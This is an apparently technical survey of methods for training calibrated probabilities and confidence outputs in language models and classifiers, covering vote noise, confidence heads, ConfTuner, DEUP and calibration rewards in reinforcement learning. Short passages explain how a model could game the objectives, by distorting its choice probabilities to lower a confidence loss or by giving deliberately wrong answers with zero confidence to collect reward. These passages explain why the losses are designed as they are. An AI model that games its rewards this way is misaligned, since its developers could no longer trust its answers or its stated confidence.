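CIFAR-10H and ChaosNLI, two datasets from around 2020 that Singh and colleagues used, are still the usual reference for human disagreement. Newer datasets tend to have far fewer votes per item. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) describes the four text datasets in the third edition of the Learning With Disagreements shared task, a competition in predicting how annotators will split. Most of these datasets have four to six judgments per item. Records of ordinary activity can provide much more data. The British maths questions that Feng and colleagues used come with 516,567 responses from 5,528 students, who were answering the questions anyway.

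If 70% of all readers would choose "technical" and n of them vote, the standard error of the vote share is √(0.7 × 0.3 / n). The standard error is 0.20 with five votes and 0.046 with 100. Halving it takes four times as many votes.

| Data | Items | Answers per item | Standard error of a 70% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths questions (Eedi) | 327 | about 1,580 | 0.01 |
| Sentence pairs (ChaosNLI) | 3,113 | 100 | 0.05 |
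| Photographs (CIFAR-10H) | 10,000 | about 50 | 0.06 |
| Irony in nine languages (shared task) | 18,778 | about 5 | 0.20 |
| Sarcasm (shared task) | 7,036 | about 4.5 | 0.21 |
| Paraphrases (shared task) | 500 | 4 | 0.23 |

One example from the irony set is a reply saying that wine has fixed everything. All three annotators called it ironic, so the target probability is 1. If only 70% of readers would see irony in it, three annotators would still all call it ironic 34% of the time.

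It also matters whose answers the share describes. The same four people judged every item in the paraphrase set, so their votes fully record what those four think but give only a very rough estimate of what anyone else would say.

A few annotators can provide more information if each of them can express doubt. Pavlovic and colleagues had about six people look at each image of a digit and answer "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9. In one of their two schemes, "unsure" counts half as much as "yes", so someone who says yes to 4 and is unsure about 9 contributes 0.67 to 4 and 0.33 to 9. The researchers avoided asking for percentages because people are poorly calibrated when they state them. The weight of one half is a convention, though, and this annotator may not think 9 is exactly half as likely as 4.

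### The floor under measured KL

Suppose a model returns the true distribution p for every message. It will still seem to be wrong, because the evaluation compares it with the vote shares p̂. When the errors in the shares are small,

KL(p̂‖p) ≈ ½ Σ (p̂_k − p_k)² / p_k

The expected squared error of each share is p_k(1 − p_k)/n, so each option contributes (1 − p_k)/(2n). The p_k sum to one, which makes the total for K options

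(K − 1) / (2n)

With three options, the floor is about 0.2 for five votes and 0.01 for 100. The exact value for p = (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and five votes is 0.227. That is more than the true divergence of 0.171 for the overconfident model that returns (0.9, 0.05, 0.05). (The formula gives too high a floor if people almost never choose some of the options.)

The noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score, since the expected value of KL(p̂‖q) is KL(p‖q) plus the expected value of KL(p̂‖p). A dataset with few votes per item can therefore still rank models fairly if it has enough items, but the scores are hard to interpret. Singh and colleagues reached a divergence of 0.319 on ChaosNLI, where the noise floor is only 0.01, so nearly all of that divergence is model error.

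Other distances have floors too. The shared task scored irony predictions by adding up the absolute differences for the two labels. No system could get near zero, which Leonardelli and colleagues describe as a perfect match. If 70% of readers find a reply ironic, even a system that answers exactly 0.7 will have an average distance of 0.35 from the shares of five votes. The best system scored 0.422, and a baseline that gives every reply the most common distribution scored 0.518. The best system may therefore be much closer to the best possible score than it is to zero.

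The three top teams reduced the noise by predicting each annotator's label separately and then combining the predictions into shares. *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025* (Ignatev, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes the second-placed system, which gives a language model ten of an annotator's earlier labels and asks for the next one. Predicting each annotator's labels makes sense because annotators in the irony set judged about 186 replies each on average, so the data contain far more evidence about each person than about each reply. But every annotator in the test data also appears in the training data, so the competition didn't test the approach on new people.

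### Sampling a model measures the model

A developer without annotators could ask a language model the same question 100 times and use the counts as a target, but the counts can reproduce the model's biases. In *Forcing Diffuse Distributions out of Language Models*, Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) asked three models for a random number between 1 and 10. Gemma and Llama-2 both gave the number five a probability of over 60%, and none of the three models produced all ten numbers in 1,000 tries. A thousand samples estimate a model's preference for five to within a few percentage points but contain no information about a fair draw.

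The counts also depend on the sampling settings. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) used ten samples at a temperature of 0.5. Sampling divides the model's scores by the temperature before the softmax, so a temperature of 0.5 doubles the gaps between them. If a model gives two one-token answers probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, the first will then come up 84% of the time instead of 70%.

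Cole and colleagues used the rate at which an answer recurs as a confidence that the answer is right, and didn't use the counts as training targets. This worked fairly well. On TriviaQA, a collection of quiz questions, the calibration error was 0.052, compared with 0.205 when the confidence was the probability of the answer's text. They left aleatoric uncertainty out of their study. Their methods were poor at recognizing ambiguous questions, with a best accuracy of 58% on a set where calling every question ambiguous would score 53%.

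Replacing human annotators with language models doesn't remove the problem. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites recent work in which the distributions of models' labels only partly matched human disagreement, and how well they matched varied by model. Such labels may be good enough for a first training stage, but developers can't use them as the ground truth for measuring errors.

### Combining a small known set with ordinary data

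Most developers will have many hard labels and few known distributions, perhaps 100,000 ordinary messages and a fully labelled subset of 1,000. A single loss can use both:

L = average of −ln q(y) over the hard-label examples
  + λ × average of KL(p‖q) over the subset
  + μ × average of (c − r)² over the subset

Here c is the output of the confidence head, and r is its target. If the confidence should predict how close the choice distribution is to the true one, r can be their overlap, 1 − ½ Σ |p_k − q_k|. The overlap is 1 when the two distributions are equal and 0 when they have no option in common. The weights λ and μ determine how much the subset counts. This formula is an illustration. Feng and colleagues also added a weighted KL term to their main loss, but they had answer shares for every question and trained no confidence head.

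In a made-up batch of five messages, the first three have hard labels and the other two have known distributions over technical, billing and sales:

| Target | Choice distribution q | Log loss or KL | Confidence c | Overlap r | Confidence loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| technical | (0.84, 0.159, 0.001) | 0.174 | 0.90 | unknown | none |
| billing | (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) | 0.511 | 0.70 | unknown | none |
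| billing | (0.80, 0.15, 0.05) | 1.897 | 0.85 | unknown | none |
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.90, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.171 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.0225 |
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.50, 0.40, 0.10) | 0.112 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.09 |

The three averages are 0.861, 0.141 and 0.056, so with both weights set to 1 the loss is 1.058. The update makes the fourth answer less certain and lowers its confidence. It raises the confidence in the fifth answer, which is close to the truth even though it is nearly a tie.

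The third message shows why the confidence loss has to skip the ordinary examples. The model gave billing a probability of 0.15, and the label was billing. Perhaps the model was wrong, or perhaps this was one of the 15% of such messages that really do belong to billing, and a single label can't distinguish the two. (A second independent label would help a little.)

The overlap r depends on q, so the developer has to treat r as a constant when computing gradients. Otherwise the model can reduce the confidence loss by distorting its choice probabilities to agree with the confidence. The model may also memorize the subset examples, because with two of them for every three ordinary ones, each subset example appears about 67 times in one pass through the ordinary data. The model's choice probabilities will then be unusually accurate on the examples that train the confidence head, so the head will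 learn to be overconfident. Reserving part of the subset for the confidence loss alone would prevent this.

Vote shares based on few votes cause more trouble for the confidence head than for the choice distribution. The noise averages out over many examples in the KL term but not in the overlap, because when q is already correct, noise in the shares can only lower the overlap. For two options and five votes, a model that returns exactly the right distribution has an average overlap of 0.83 with the vote shares if readers split 70/30, and 0.92 if they split 95/5. The head would therefore learn to report less confidence on ambiguous messages, treating aleatoric uncertainty as epistemic when it is supposed to separate the two. With 100 votes, the average overlaps are 0.96 and 0.98, and the problem nearly disappears.

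### An unrepresentative subset

Annotating mainly difficult examples saves votes on clear ones, but it overrepresents disagreement. Singh and colleagues sorted the CIFAR-10H photographs into ten bins by how much the viewers disagreed and took up to 200 from each, which left 1,103 of the 10,000. This is a sensible way to study disagreement, but disputed photographs are far more common in the selection than in the full set.

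Such a selection distorts the probabilities if it is used as the subset in a combined loss and the model can't tell clear and disputed examples apart. Suppose that in a group of similar-looking messages, 90% have a true probability of 0.99 of being technical and 10% have a true probability of 0.5. The calibrated answer for the whole group is 0.941. If the subset contains equal numbers of both kinds, its average is 0.745. With equal weight on the ordinary data and the subset, the optimum is halfway between these averages, at 0.843, so the model would give 84% to messages that are technical 94% of the time.

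Weighting the clear examples in the subset by 1.8 and the disputed ones by 0.2 brings the average back to 0.941. This works only if the developer knows how the selection changed the proportions. Drawing the subset at random from the ordinary data is simpler and safer. Avoiding or correcting skew matters even more for the confidence head than for the choice distribution, because the confidence head isn't trained on ordinary examples that could offset it.

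Constructed problems are the extreme case, because an urn puzzle looks nothing like a support message. A head trained only on urn puzzles could learn that the model's probabilities are accurate whenever the text mentions coloured balls. Only experiments can show whether any of this training is useful elsewhere.

### From constructed problems to natural questions

Training on known distributions changes how models answer other kinds of questions. Zhang, Schwarzschild and colleagues fine-tuned their three models with the KL objective. On random numbers from 1 to 10, the entropy of the answers rose from between 1.07 and 1.88, depending on the model, to at least 2.28, out of a maximum of 2.30. They then took six groups of tasks, such as naming a random fruit, an African country or a date in June, trained on five groups and tested on the sixth. All three models gave much more varied answers to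 the held-out tasks, although their answers for fruits and countries were still much less varied than after training on those tasks directly.

However, the correct answers to all these tasks were spread out, and the test measured how spread out the model's answers were, so a model that had only learned to flatten its probabilities would have passed. An urn with nine red balls and one white ball would be a better test, because flattening the probabilities would give the wrong answer.

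Qiu and colleagues tested a more demanding skill, learning from evidence. They fine-tuned one copy of each model on the travellers' actual choices and another on the Bayesian Assistant's recommendations, which are often wrong. These are the accuracies for Gemma 2 9B (in the flight and hotel tasks, after the last round):

| Task | Untrained | Trained on actual choices | Trained on the Assistant's recommendations |
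|---|---|---|---|
| Flights (the training task) | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Hotels | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Web shopping with real products | 54% | 61% | 73% |

Llama and Qwen models showed the same order. The Assistant's guesses are probably better to train on because they depend only on evidence the model can also see, while the actual choice depends partly on preferences that nobody could have inferred yet.

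This is good evidence that a skill learned in a simulator can transfer, but weak evidence about calibration. As Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues point out, the training target was the Assistant's single recommendation in each round. If the true probability of flight 2 is 0.7, the Assistant recommends flight 2 every time, so the model minimises log loss by giving flight 2 a probability of 1. Training on the actual choices would instead push it towards 0.7. Bayesian teaching therefore has the same flaw as training on majority votes, even though it produces better recommendations.

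*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study of the same Gemma models' probabilities, partly supports this. The model trained on recommendations agreed with the Assistant's choice 84% of the time, against 69% for the one trained on actual choices. Its uncertainty also correlated more strongly with the Assistant's (0.61 against 0.30). But the models put more probability on their top answer than the Assistant did, so the researchers sharpened the Assistant's distribution before measuring the KL divergence from it. The results, 0.10 and 0.26 on the rounds where the models agreed with the Assistant, therefore don't show that either model is calibrated.

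Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues did train on whole distributions, and they measured calibration on ordinary multiple-choice benchmarks unrelated to their scenarios. The table gives the expected calibration error of Llama-3-8B. "Rescaled" means they divided all the scores by one number, fitted separately for each benchmark.

| Benchmark | Untrained | Untrained, rescaled | Trained on the programs' distributions | Trained and rescaled |
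|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.281 | 0.100 | 0.112 | 0.069 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.462 | 0.245 | 0.275 | 0.223 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 0.196 | 0.023 | 0.064 | 0.032 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.158 | 0.062 | 0.058 | 0.051 |
| Winogrande (pronouns) | 0.289 | 0.126 | 0.094 | 0.080 |

Training on invented tournaments and patients removed 40% to 70% of the calibration error on questions of a different type. This is roughly as much as rescaling removed, and the training required no labelled data from the benchmarks. The result is the most direct evidence so far that training on constructed problems with known distributions can improve calibration on natural ones.

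Some of the gain must come from simply flattening the model's probabilities, since the untrained model was badly overconfident and rescaling alone helped so much. A control run that trained the model towards a single number, the average of each distribution, reduced the error on MMLU only to 0.216. The full distributions clearly matter, but a control with flat, uninformative targets would have been a better test. Flattening can't explain the whole gain, because on four of the five benchmarks the trained model was still better calibrated than the untrained one after both had been rescaled, and accuracy on MMLU rose from 60.0% to 61.2%.

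The same model did worse on Qiu and colleagues' flight task, where it had to infer preferences over several rounds. Training cut its log loss from 2.91 to 1.25, which is still worse than the 1.10 it would have scored by giving each of the three flights a probability of one third.

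## Training a separate output to predict how reliable the answer is

The layer that picks an answer may be poorly suited to estimating whether the answer is right. Suppose the backbone represents how unfamiliar a message's vocabulary is. Answers to unfamiliar messages should be less certain, so gaps of 1.66 and −1.66 between the scores for technical and billing should both shrink towards zero. But the standard classification head multiplies the representation by fixed weights and adds up the results. Unfamiliarity can therefore only add the same amount to both gaps, which brings one closer to zero and pushes the other further away. A separate confidence head can lower its output when the vocabulary is unfamiliar.

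This argument is weaker if the backbone trains together with the classification head, because the backbone can then learn to shrink the gaps itself. Models that write free text have another reason to need a second output. An answer's probability is split among its many phrasings, so the probability of any one phrasing is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024) found that the text's probability hardly predicted correctness on open questions, while the top option's probability predicted it well on multiple-choice ones. A classifier with a fixed list of options doesn't have this problem, so results on open questions may overstate what it would gain from a confidence head.

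### Correctness or distance from the truth

A confidence head can predict whether the chosen answer is right. Every ordinary training example supplies a target r, which is 1 if the top option matches the hard label and 0 if it doesn't. With c for the head's output, the usual loss is

L = −r ln c − (1 − r) ln(1 − c)

This is log loss for a yes-or-no question, so its expected value is lowest when c equals the probability that the answer is right.

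Alternatively, the head can predict how far the choice distribution lies from the true one. These three invented messages show how little the two targets have to do with each other:

| True distribution | Model's distribution | Chance that the top answer is right | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) | (0.9, 0.05, 0.05) | 0.70 | 0.171 |
| (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) | 0.50 | 0 |
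| (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | 0.98 | 0.424 |

The model's top answer to the third message is almost certainly right, even though its predicted distribution for that message is the furthest from the true one. For the second message, the predicted distribution matches the true one exactly, but the top answer is wrong half the time. A head can learn the probability that the top answer is right from hard labels alone, but it needs the fully labelled subset, or some substitute for it, to learn the divergence between the predicted and true distributions.

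The two targets also differ in what they can add. If the choice distribution is already as good as the backbone's representation allows, its top probability is the best available prediction of correctness, and a head reading the same representation can't improve on it. The head can still learn something about the distribution's distance from the truth. The fair coin and the Madrid kiosk both get 0.5, but the backbone represents the two questions quite differently, so the head can learn to report an error of zero for the coin and a large one for the kiosk (a KL divergence of 0.69).

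### Thirty answers to every question

Most work on confidence heads for language models builds on *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022). The paper adds a value head, a small layer that outputs one number, to a model with 52 billion parameters. The head predicts the probability that the model will answer a question correctly. It receives the question but no proposed answer.

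The researchers made the training labels by sampling 30 answers from the model to each TriviaQA question at a temperature of 1. If 20 answers were right, they added 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know" to the training set. The copies work like a single soft label of 0.67, which has a standard error of about 0.09 because it is estimated from only 30 samples. The researchers applied the loss at the last token of the question and fine-tuned the whole model along with the head. They used very large batches of 7,680 examples because the labels were so noisy.

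The label measures how often the model succeeds, which isn't quite the same as whether it knows the answer. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with an example. If a model is asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks an integer in that range at random, it will be right about three times in four, and so appear to know the answer fairly well.

A classifier makes the sampling unnecessary, because it already returns the probabilities that the samples would estimate. The correctness of a sampled answer may also be the wrong training target. For the first message in the table, a sampled answer is right with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.05 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.645, while the top answer is right with probability 0.70. A developer whose software always acts on the top answer should train the confidence output on whether that answer is right.

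Kadavath and colleagues trained one version of the head on TriviaQA only and another on TriviaQA, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, which asks for the missing last word of a passage. They trained neither version on GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems.

| Test | AUROC, trained on TriviaQA | AUROC, trained on four tasks | Brier score, trained on TriviaQA | Brier score, trained on four tasks |
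|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

On new TriviaQA questions, the head was very well calibrated. On arithmetic, the head trained on trivia ranked the questions extremely well but gave them poor probabilities. On LAMBADA, it gave low scores to nearly everything, and its Brier score of 0.431 is much worse than the 0.25 it would have got by always answering 0.5. Training on more tasks also improved the ranking on GSM8K, but the head changed from mostly underconfident to overconfident on that dataset.

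These Brier scores measure calibration imperfectly because the evaluation counts a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers are right. A head that correctly returns 0.67 when 20 of 30 answers are right therefore still receives a penalty of 0.11.

The head did respond sensibly to new information. The head predicted an 18% chance that the model knew which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The prediction rose to 78% when the prompt included an encyclopedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame, although the head's training had included no questions with articles attached.

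The same kind of label also works partway through an answer. *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) cuts a model's reasoning off at several points, forces it to finish several times from each point, and trains a head to predict the share of correct results.

### Which layer to read

Kadavath and colleagues put their head on top of the model, but the last layer may not be the best one to use. It mainly prepares the next token, and information about reliability is often just as easy to extract from earlier layers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) tested layers throughout six open models, again using only the question. Early layers predicted correctness poorly. Performance levelled off around the middle layers, and the best layer was usually somewhere between those and the last.

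Their head takes the average representation of questions the model gets right, subtracts the average for those it gets wrong, and measures how far a new question lies along the resulting direction. On TriviaQA, as few as 160 labelled questions gave solid results, and 2,560 did as well as all 48,540. The direction also worked on other factual questions but was nearly useless on GSM8K. The head outputs a score with no fixed scale, so a developer who needs a confidence still has to convert the score into a probability using labelled examples.

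Trying every layer and keeping the best one inflates the result unless the search uses separate data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues reserved 10,000 questions for this search. Li, Ma and Wang (2026), in *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, avoided the search by choosing in advance to read the layer 70% of the way up the model.

The predictor can also use all the model's layers. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) studied models that issue commands to other software. Their method decodes a provisional command from every layer and measures how similar each one is to the final command. A command that formed gradually may deserve more trust than one that changed in the last few layers. A small classifier then combines these similarities with the probability of the final command.

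For Llama3-8B, this reduced the calibration error from 0.184 for the raw probability to 0.040. Correcting the raw probability using the same labelled examples did as well, at 0.039. But the extra layers helped separate good commands from bad ones, and the average benefit of acting on the confidence rose from 0.118 to 0.144 (on a scale where a right command scores 1 and doing nothing scores 0).

The token position being read also matters. In *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) detected errors better by reading the exact tokens that contain the answer. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026), the representation of the line break just after the answer explained 38% of the variation in the model's stated confidence, beyond what the answer's token probabilities explained.

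### Whether the head sees the answer

A head that reads only the question can't distinguish a right answer from a wrong one if the model might give either. A classifier always gives the same answer to the same message, so the head could in principle work out which answer that is, but a simple head that takes a weighted sum of the representation's numbers can't. With two options, the choice depends on the sign of the gap between their scores, and the confidence should grow with the size of the gap in either direction. A weighted sum can't grow in both directions. Giving the head the choice probabilities as additional inputs solves the problem with almost no extra computation, and adding a hidden layer may solve it too.

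A hidden layer isn't always an improvement, though. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) compared a linear head with one that had a hidden layer. After a correction fitted on labelled data, the head with the hidden layer had a lower expected calibration error (0.039 versus 0.072) but a worse Brier score.

If the answer is text, the developer can append it to the question and run the model again. Kapoor and colleagues tested how much the answer contributes by keeping the correctness labels in the training set but replacing the model's answers with unrelated wrong ones, so that only the question could help predict the label. The resulting confidence was much worse than with the real answers, but about as good as when a head on a frozen backbone was given the real answers. Such a head apparently gets much of its performance from recognizing hard questions.

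### Whether the backbone changes too

Adding a confidence head to a frozen backbone doesn't change the choice probabilities, and running the head takes almost no extra computation. Kapoor and colleagues compared this setup with two that train the backbone through LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to the fixed weights. One keeps the confidence head. The other replaces the head with a prompt that asks whether the proposed answer is correct, and reads the probabilities of the labels for yes and no.

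The experiments used about 20,000 graded answers from 16 benchmarks and six language models. On multiple-choice exam questions, training a head on a frozen backbone was enough to beat the simpler methods. On the open-ended versions of the same questions, only the methods that trained the backbone worked well, and the one with a prompt did best. About 1,000 graded answers were enough to outperform the methods without training, and the benefit of adding more shrank after about 5,000.

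Training the backbone can easily damage calibration. Without any restraint, the expected calibration error averaged 0.299 over the six models. Adding a penalty to the loss to keep the models' predictions close to the original ones reduced the error to 0.108 and barely changed the AUROC (from 0.702 to 0.716).

Training the backbone to judge answers also leaves it with different weights from the version that gives them, so the system has to switch between the two. A classifier that must return both outputs in one pass needs either a frozen backbone or one shared set of weights.

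However, the model that predicts whether an answer is right can be different from the one that gave it. Mistral 7B predicted LLaMA-2 7B's mistakes better than LLaMA-2 7B predicted its own. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues likewise found that heads using a model's own representations did no better on standard tests than heads using another model's.

### When to train the head

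When both outputs are trained at once, the target for the confidence keeps changing. Early in training, the classifier may send a message to billing when it belongs to technical, so the head learns to give low confidence for that message. A few thousand steps later, the classifier may get the message right, and the confidence should then be high. Kapoor and colleagues expect this to make it difficult to train one model to do both. They trained the confidence afterwards, on answers that no longer changed.

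*Socrates Loss* (Gómez-Gálvez, Olenyi and colleagues) describes a related trade-off in image classification and similar tasks. Methods that change the objective partway through training classify well but are unstable and less well calibrated, while methods that use one loss throughout are stable but classify less well. The paper proposes a single loss with an added "unknown" option, whose probability affects how strongly the loss penalizes the model.

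A head trained after the classifier can become overconfident if the developer reuses the classifier's training data. Suppose that a fine-tuned classifier gets 99% of its 10,000 training messages right, because it has memorized many of them, but only 85% of new messages. A head trained on those 10,000 messages sees only 100 errors and learns that answers are right 99% of the time, so on new messages it will be overconfident by 14 percentage points on average. It also has few errors to learn from, and those are unusual because the classifier made them even after training on the same messages. Lahlou, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *DEUP*, warn for the same reason that a predictor trained on errors from the training set will generally underestimate uncertainty.

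The remedy is to evaluate the classifier only on examples it hasn't trained on. If labels are scarce, the developer can split the data into five parts, train on four, score the fifth, and repeat until every example has a score from a classifier that didn't train on it. Li, Ma and Wang used this procedure, known as cross-fitting, to combine several predictors of errors.

Cross-fitting is riskier when the backbone is fine-tuned. It produces five backbones with somewhat different internal representations, and a head trained on those may work poorly on the final backbone's. Cross-fitting is safer when the head takes only the choice probabilities as input or the backbone is frozen. Otherwise, holding back some messages from the start is simpler. Results from Kapoor and colleagues suggest that about a thousand may be enough.

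### Confidence as a token

Instead of adding a head, a developer can teach the model to state its confidence as a number and train the probabilities of the possible numbers. Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, have the model answer a question and then write "Confidence:" followed by a number from 0 to 100. At that point they take the model's probabilities for the 101 numbers, rescaled to sum to one. With q_i for the probability of the number i, N = 100, and y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

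L = Σ q_i (y − i/N)²

This is the Brier score the model would get on average if it drew its stated confidence from those probabilities. One graded answer per question is enough, so sampling 30 is unnecessary.

If the answer is right with probability η, the expected loss is Σ q_i (i/N − η)² + η(1 − η). The second term is fixed, and the first is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the number closest to η. The loss is therefore a proper scoring rule for the stated number, up to rounding. Unlike the Brier score of the average number, it also penalizes spread. If η is 0.7, a model that always states 70 has an expected loss of 0.21, while one that states 40 or 100 with equal probability has the same average but an expected loss of 0.30.

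Li and colleagues trained three models on HotpotQA, whose questions require several steps of reasoning, and tested them there and on four other tasks. This table gives the expected calibration error:

| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Mean of four other tasks, before | Mean of four other tasks, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.480 | 0.041 | 0.226 | 0.125 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.677 | 0.103 | 0.380 | 0.210 |
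| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.631 | 0.421 | 0.315 | 0.254 |

ConfTuner had a lower error than three competing methods in 13 of the 15 combinations of model and task. On the new tasks it removed between a fifth and a half of the original error, which is useful but leaves at least half of it. None of the three competitors simply corrects the model's original stated confidence using the HotpotQA labels. That comparison would have been the most informative, because the untrained models were so overconfident on HotpotQA that almost any downward correction would have helped.

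Qwen improved much less than the others, possibly because the gradient on each number's score is proportional to the probability the model already gives that number. A model that puts nearly all its probability on 99 or 100 will therefore learn very slowly to give other numbers. Squared error has the same weakness when it is used to train choice probabilities through a softmax.

Stating confidence in text suits models that already write out their answers. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence at the end of a chain of reasoning, and other methods use a reward to train stated confidence. With a classifier that generates no text, the developer would have to append the chosen answer and run the model on the extra tokens. This takes longer than reading the confidence from a separate output head, but it lets the model use the chosen answer as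 input.

### Predicting the error of the distribution

All of these methods predict correctness. Lahlou and colleagues instead aim to estimate how far the model's predicted distribution is from the true one. Under log loss, this distance is the expected loss minus the entropy of the true distribution, which is the loss that no model could avoid.

Direct Epistemic Uncertainty Prediction estimates the two quantities separately. A second model learns to predict the classifier's loss on held-out examples. For the first message in the earlier table, the log loss is 0.105 when the label is "technical" and 2.996 when it is "billing" or "sales". If 70% of such messages are labelled "technical", a second model trained with squared error will learn the average loss, 0.973. Subtracting the entropy of 0.802 gives the true divergence, 0.171.

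This approach is appealing because ordinary hard labels are enough to learn the expected loss, and the fully labelled subset has to supply only the entropy, which is the unavoidable part of that loss. Lahlou and colleagues suggest estimating the unavoidable part from other sources where they exist, such as repeated measurements or the known error of a laboratory instrument. If nothing is available, they set it to zero and treat the whole expected loss as a cautious upper limit on the avoidable part. That is acceptable for ranking examples that are about equally noisy, but a fair coin would then get an error of 0.69 even if the model correctly gave each side a probability of 0.5.

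Subtraction also makes the estimate sensitive to small errors. An error of 0.1 in either number is small compared with 0.973 or 0.802 but is more than half of 0.171, and the result can be negative. Entropies calculated from a few votes are too low on average. With five votes on this message, the average shortfall is 0.227, so the estimated divergence would be more than twice the true one. With 100 votes, it would be only about 0.01 too high.

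Another common approach is to train several classifiers and measure how much they disagree. Lahlou and colleagues object that this misses errors the classifiers share, such as those caused by a limitation of their common design. A predictor trained on actual losses can detect such errors if they occur in the held-out data. Lahlou and colleagues tested their method on tasks including image classification and predicting how drugs work in combination, so its value for language models can only be inferred.

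*Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models* (Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues, 2024) uses a much larger model's output in place of the unknown true distribution. A small model's prediction may be uncertain both after "Vänern is the largest lake in", which has one right answer, and after "Vänern is", which has many reasonable continuations. The paper labels this uncertainty "epistemic" if the large model's prediction is certain and "aleatoric" if it is also uncertain. A head is then trained to predict the label from the small model's frozen representations alone.

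The researchers selected tokens on which the small model was about equally unsure (an entropy between 2 and 3 bits), so that its own entropy would reveal almost nothing. They also balanced the two labels, and matched the preceding tokens so that the head couldn't rely on them. The heads trained on Wikipedia articles written after the models' training data ended, to keep the large model from simply remembering the text. These are the AUROCs of linear heads:

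| Small and large model | Wikipedia | Questions and answers | European Parliament | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B and 30B | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.79 | 0.82 |
| LLaMA 7B and 65B | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Pythia 1.4B and 12B | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.67 |

For the two LLaMA pairs, a threshold on the small model's own entropy reached only 0.54 on Wikipedia. The small model's representations evidently contain information that its output probabilities lack about the kind of uncertainty, and some of that information carries over to other kinds of text. The middle layers worked best here too.

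The test was easier than real use because the researchers left out tokens on which the large model was only moderately certain. With those tokens included, accuracy for LLaMA 7B and 65B fell from about 85% to about 75%. The balanced labels also make it hard to say how often an "epistemic" warning would be right in ordinary text.

A developer could adapt the method to a classifier by running a larger model on thousands of unlabelled messages and training the head to predict the KL divergence between the two models' distributions. This would be much cheaper than collecting 100 votes for each message. But the head would not detect errors caused by information that both models lack. For example, if both models split their probability similarly between technical and billing because neither has information about how this particular company divides its work, the head will predict a small divergence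 even if the classifier's distribution is far from the correct one.

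## Rewarding calibrated probabilities with reinforcement learning

The losses described so far compare a model's output with a target, and training adjusts the weights using the gradient of the loss. This is difficult when the model writes out its reasoning before answering, because gradients can't pass through sampled words. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem. The model writes several responses to the same question, a program scores each one, and training makes the responses with above-average scores more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

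This reward ignores confidence. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) used it to train Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, after removing some of the paragraphs needed to answer many of them. Accuracy rose from 39.7% to 63.0%, but when the model was then asked for its confidence, its calibration error was 0.37. That error equals the gap between 63% accuracy and 100% confidence, so the model must have been stating almost 100% every time, which fits its AUROC of 0.50.

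The same calculation gives an average stated confidence of about 93% for the untrained model. On HotpotQA, the calibration error still fell (from 0.53), but only because the answers improved. On six other datasets, where accuracy hardly changed, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

### Adding a scoring rule to the reward

Damani and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning with Calibration Rewards (RLCR), has the model state a confidence q after its answer and subtracts a Brier penalty from the reward. With y equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one,

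R = y − (q − y)²

Suppose an answer has a 0.7 chance of being right. If the model outputs a confidence of 0.7, its reward is 1 − 0.09 = 0.91 when the answer is right and −0.49 when it is wrong, for an average of 0.7 × 0.91 − 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.49. If it outputs 1.0, its reward is 1 or −1, for an average of 0.40.

If an answer has probability η of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected reward is η² − (q − η)². The best q is therefore η, which gives an expected reward of η². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the model gains nothing by choosing a worse answer whose probability it can state more precisely.

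The reward needs the correctness term because, with the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating zero confidence. Log loss is also a proper scoring rule, but it has this weakness even with the correctness term. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would score 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer given with zero confidence would score 0. Damani and colleagues prove that a suitably weighted, bounded scoring rule avoids this problem.

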